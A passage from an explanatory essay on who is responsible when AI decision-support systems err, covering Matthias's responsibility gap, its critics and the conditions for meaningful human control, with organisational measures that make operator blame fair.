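| Setting | Claims flagged | Frauds caught | Honest claimants under suspicion | Time per flagged claim, if staff have 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
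| Strict | 1,000 | 90 | 910 | 6 minutes |
| Lenient | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30 minutes |

The manager who chooses the setting decides whether catching 30 more frauds is worth putting 770 more honest people under suspicion. The officials who examine the flagged claims have no say in that decision, and the manager also determines how carefully they can work. An official who wastes the six minutes is still at fault. But if six minutes is too short to examine a claim properly, the manager is mainly responsible for the resulting errors. Jovchevski and colleagues judged the hurried approval of Lavender's targets in much the same way.

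An organisation can also pressure operators without giving them orders. Smith and colleagues describe a scenario in which the body that advises Britain's health service says doctors may use an AI system, so a hospital buys it. A doctor's insurer and patient then expect the doctor to use it. Each expectation is reasonable, but together they leave the doctor with less freedom to refuse the system than the company had to sell it.

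If a system is poorly suited to its use, either the seller or the buyer may be responsible. Kirsten Martin argues that a company that sells a risk-assessment tool to courts takes on responsibility for the ethical effects of the tool's biases and secrecy there, because the company knows what design choices it made. However, the developers of the risk-assessment tool COMPAS designed it for prison and probation staff. If a court adopts such a tool for sentencing without the company's encouragement, the court is more responsible for the poor fit.

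### Is anybody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some harms there is no suitable person to hold responsible. His argument has four premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict everything they will do.
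3. Neither group therefore has enough control over some of what these machines do.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If all four are true, these machines will cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. A healthy person who receives a false diagnosis may suffer badly, but the programmer did everything possible and the machine's limits were known.

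Matthias dismissed the idea of having a human expert verify each diagnosis, on the grounds that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. But experts can benefit from decision support too. CORA made the dermatology physicians who used it more accurate, even though they were experts. When an expert has the time and evidence to check the advice, someone has control, and the third premise is false.

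But human approval does not always provide control. Matthias also thought that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, works too fast or handles too many variables. Some advisory systems fit this description, and users in van den Hoven's "epistemic niche" cannot question the computer's output. If such a user approves bad advice, the signature shows who approved it but does not make it fair to blame them. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends on what the operator could have checked.

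The second premise is also doubtful for many advisory systems. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. A program that stays fixed after release does not raise this problem, because its maker can measure how often it fails and in which cases. Matthias objects that statistics cannot rule out a particular error and so do not help to assign responsibility. That standard is too strict, because a driver with worn brakes cannot predict which stop will fail but is still responsible for the crash. Matthias does allow that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings. It is often much easier to find who is responsible for that decision than for an individual error by the machine.

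Other philosophers have challenged the gap more directly. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that military commanders can have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm to be responsible for that harm. His reasoning might extend to hospital managers, who can decide where doctors use a program without predicting its output. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Peter Königs (2022) questions why a gap would be a moral problem even if one existed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues both that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

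One of Matthias's own examples supports Königs. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. A responsibility gap is more troubling when somebody could have prevented it, for example when a company sells a hospital an opaque system and the hospital gives its doctors no time to question it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci describe a related "active responsibility gap", which arises when the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent harm. Organisations can close that gap before anyone is hurt.

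In the Blog of the APA, Goetze argues that developers and the organisations that use their systems should take responsibility even if nobody can fairly blame them. Parents do this when they apologise for a child's behaviour and repair the damage. Developers and organisations should likewise explain a system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and correct them, and replace any system whose decisions they cannot explain. Companies have even more reason than parents to take responsibility, since they profit from what they release. But if this duty depends on their willingness to accept it, an injured person has little assurance that anyone will repair the harm.

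### Keeping decisions under human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018, adapting an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They apply the conditions to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, not just to the operator.

The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program meant to warn farmers about wolves. If its training pictures showed wolves only in snow and huskies only in towns, it might learn to recognise snow and mistake a wolf in a town for a husky.

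In the engine-fire example, the pilot's reason for shutting down an engine is that it is burning. Suppose the detector also sounds when moisture gets into its wiring. If the pilot checks the temperature gauge first, the shutdown again depends on the state of the engine. If the procedure leaves no time for that check, damp wiring can cause a healthy engine to be shut down, even though the pilot moves the lever.

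The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person with enough knowledge and moral awareness to answer for it. If the detector gave six false alarms that month and a manager knew but left it in service, the manager meets this condition. The pilot meets it only if the pilot has learned how the detector can fail and understands that checking is part of the job. If six technicians each recorded one false alarm and nobody compared the records, perhaps no one knew enough. The airline could have avoided this by making someone responsible for reviewing the records.

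These conditions do not require the operator to have the final say. The relevant reasons can come from designers or policymakers, and tracing requires only one suitable person. Pilots are expected to obey a TCAS resolution advisory, but it can still satisfy both conditions because it responds to the positions of the aircraft and the people who designed and approved it understand how it works. A system in which an analyst approves a target every few seconds may satisfy neither condition.

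Meaningful human control is therefore not enough to make it fair to hold the operator responsible. An organisation that expects operators to answer for their decisions must also provide:

- enough time to compare the advice with other evidence, or else a clear rule to follow the advice, with the organisation answering for the results;
- information about how often the system fails, in what kinds of case, and what has changed since the last update, which the pilots of the 737 MAX did not have for MCAS;
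- evidence that does not come from the system, such as an engine gauge or a patient's own account;
- regular practice without the system, including practice in noticing that something is wrong;
- freedom to dissent, so that an operator with good reasons for an override faces no penalty just because the advice proved correct;
- a safe way to report faults, and a person with the authority to act on the reports.

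An operator who has all of these measures and still does not look at the gauges has little excuse. If the organisation withholds one, it becomes more responsible for the resulting errors, though operators must still report what they notice. Most of these measures take staff time, and a hospital may reasonably decide that they are not worth the time when a system is very accurate. It should then stop telling its doctors that the decision is theirs, and name the person who will be responsible for the system's mistakes.
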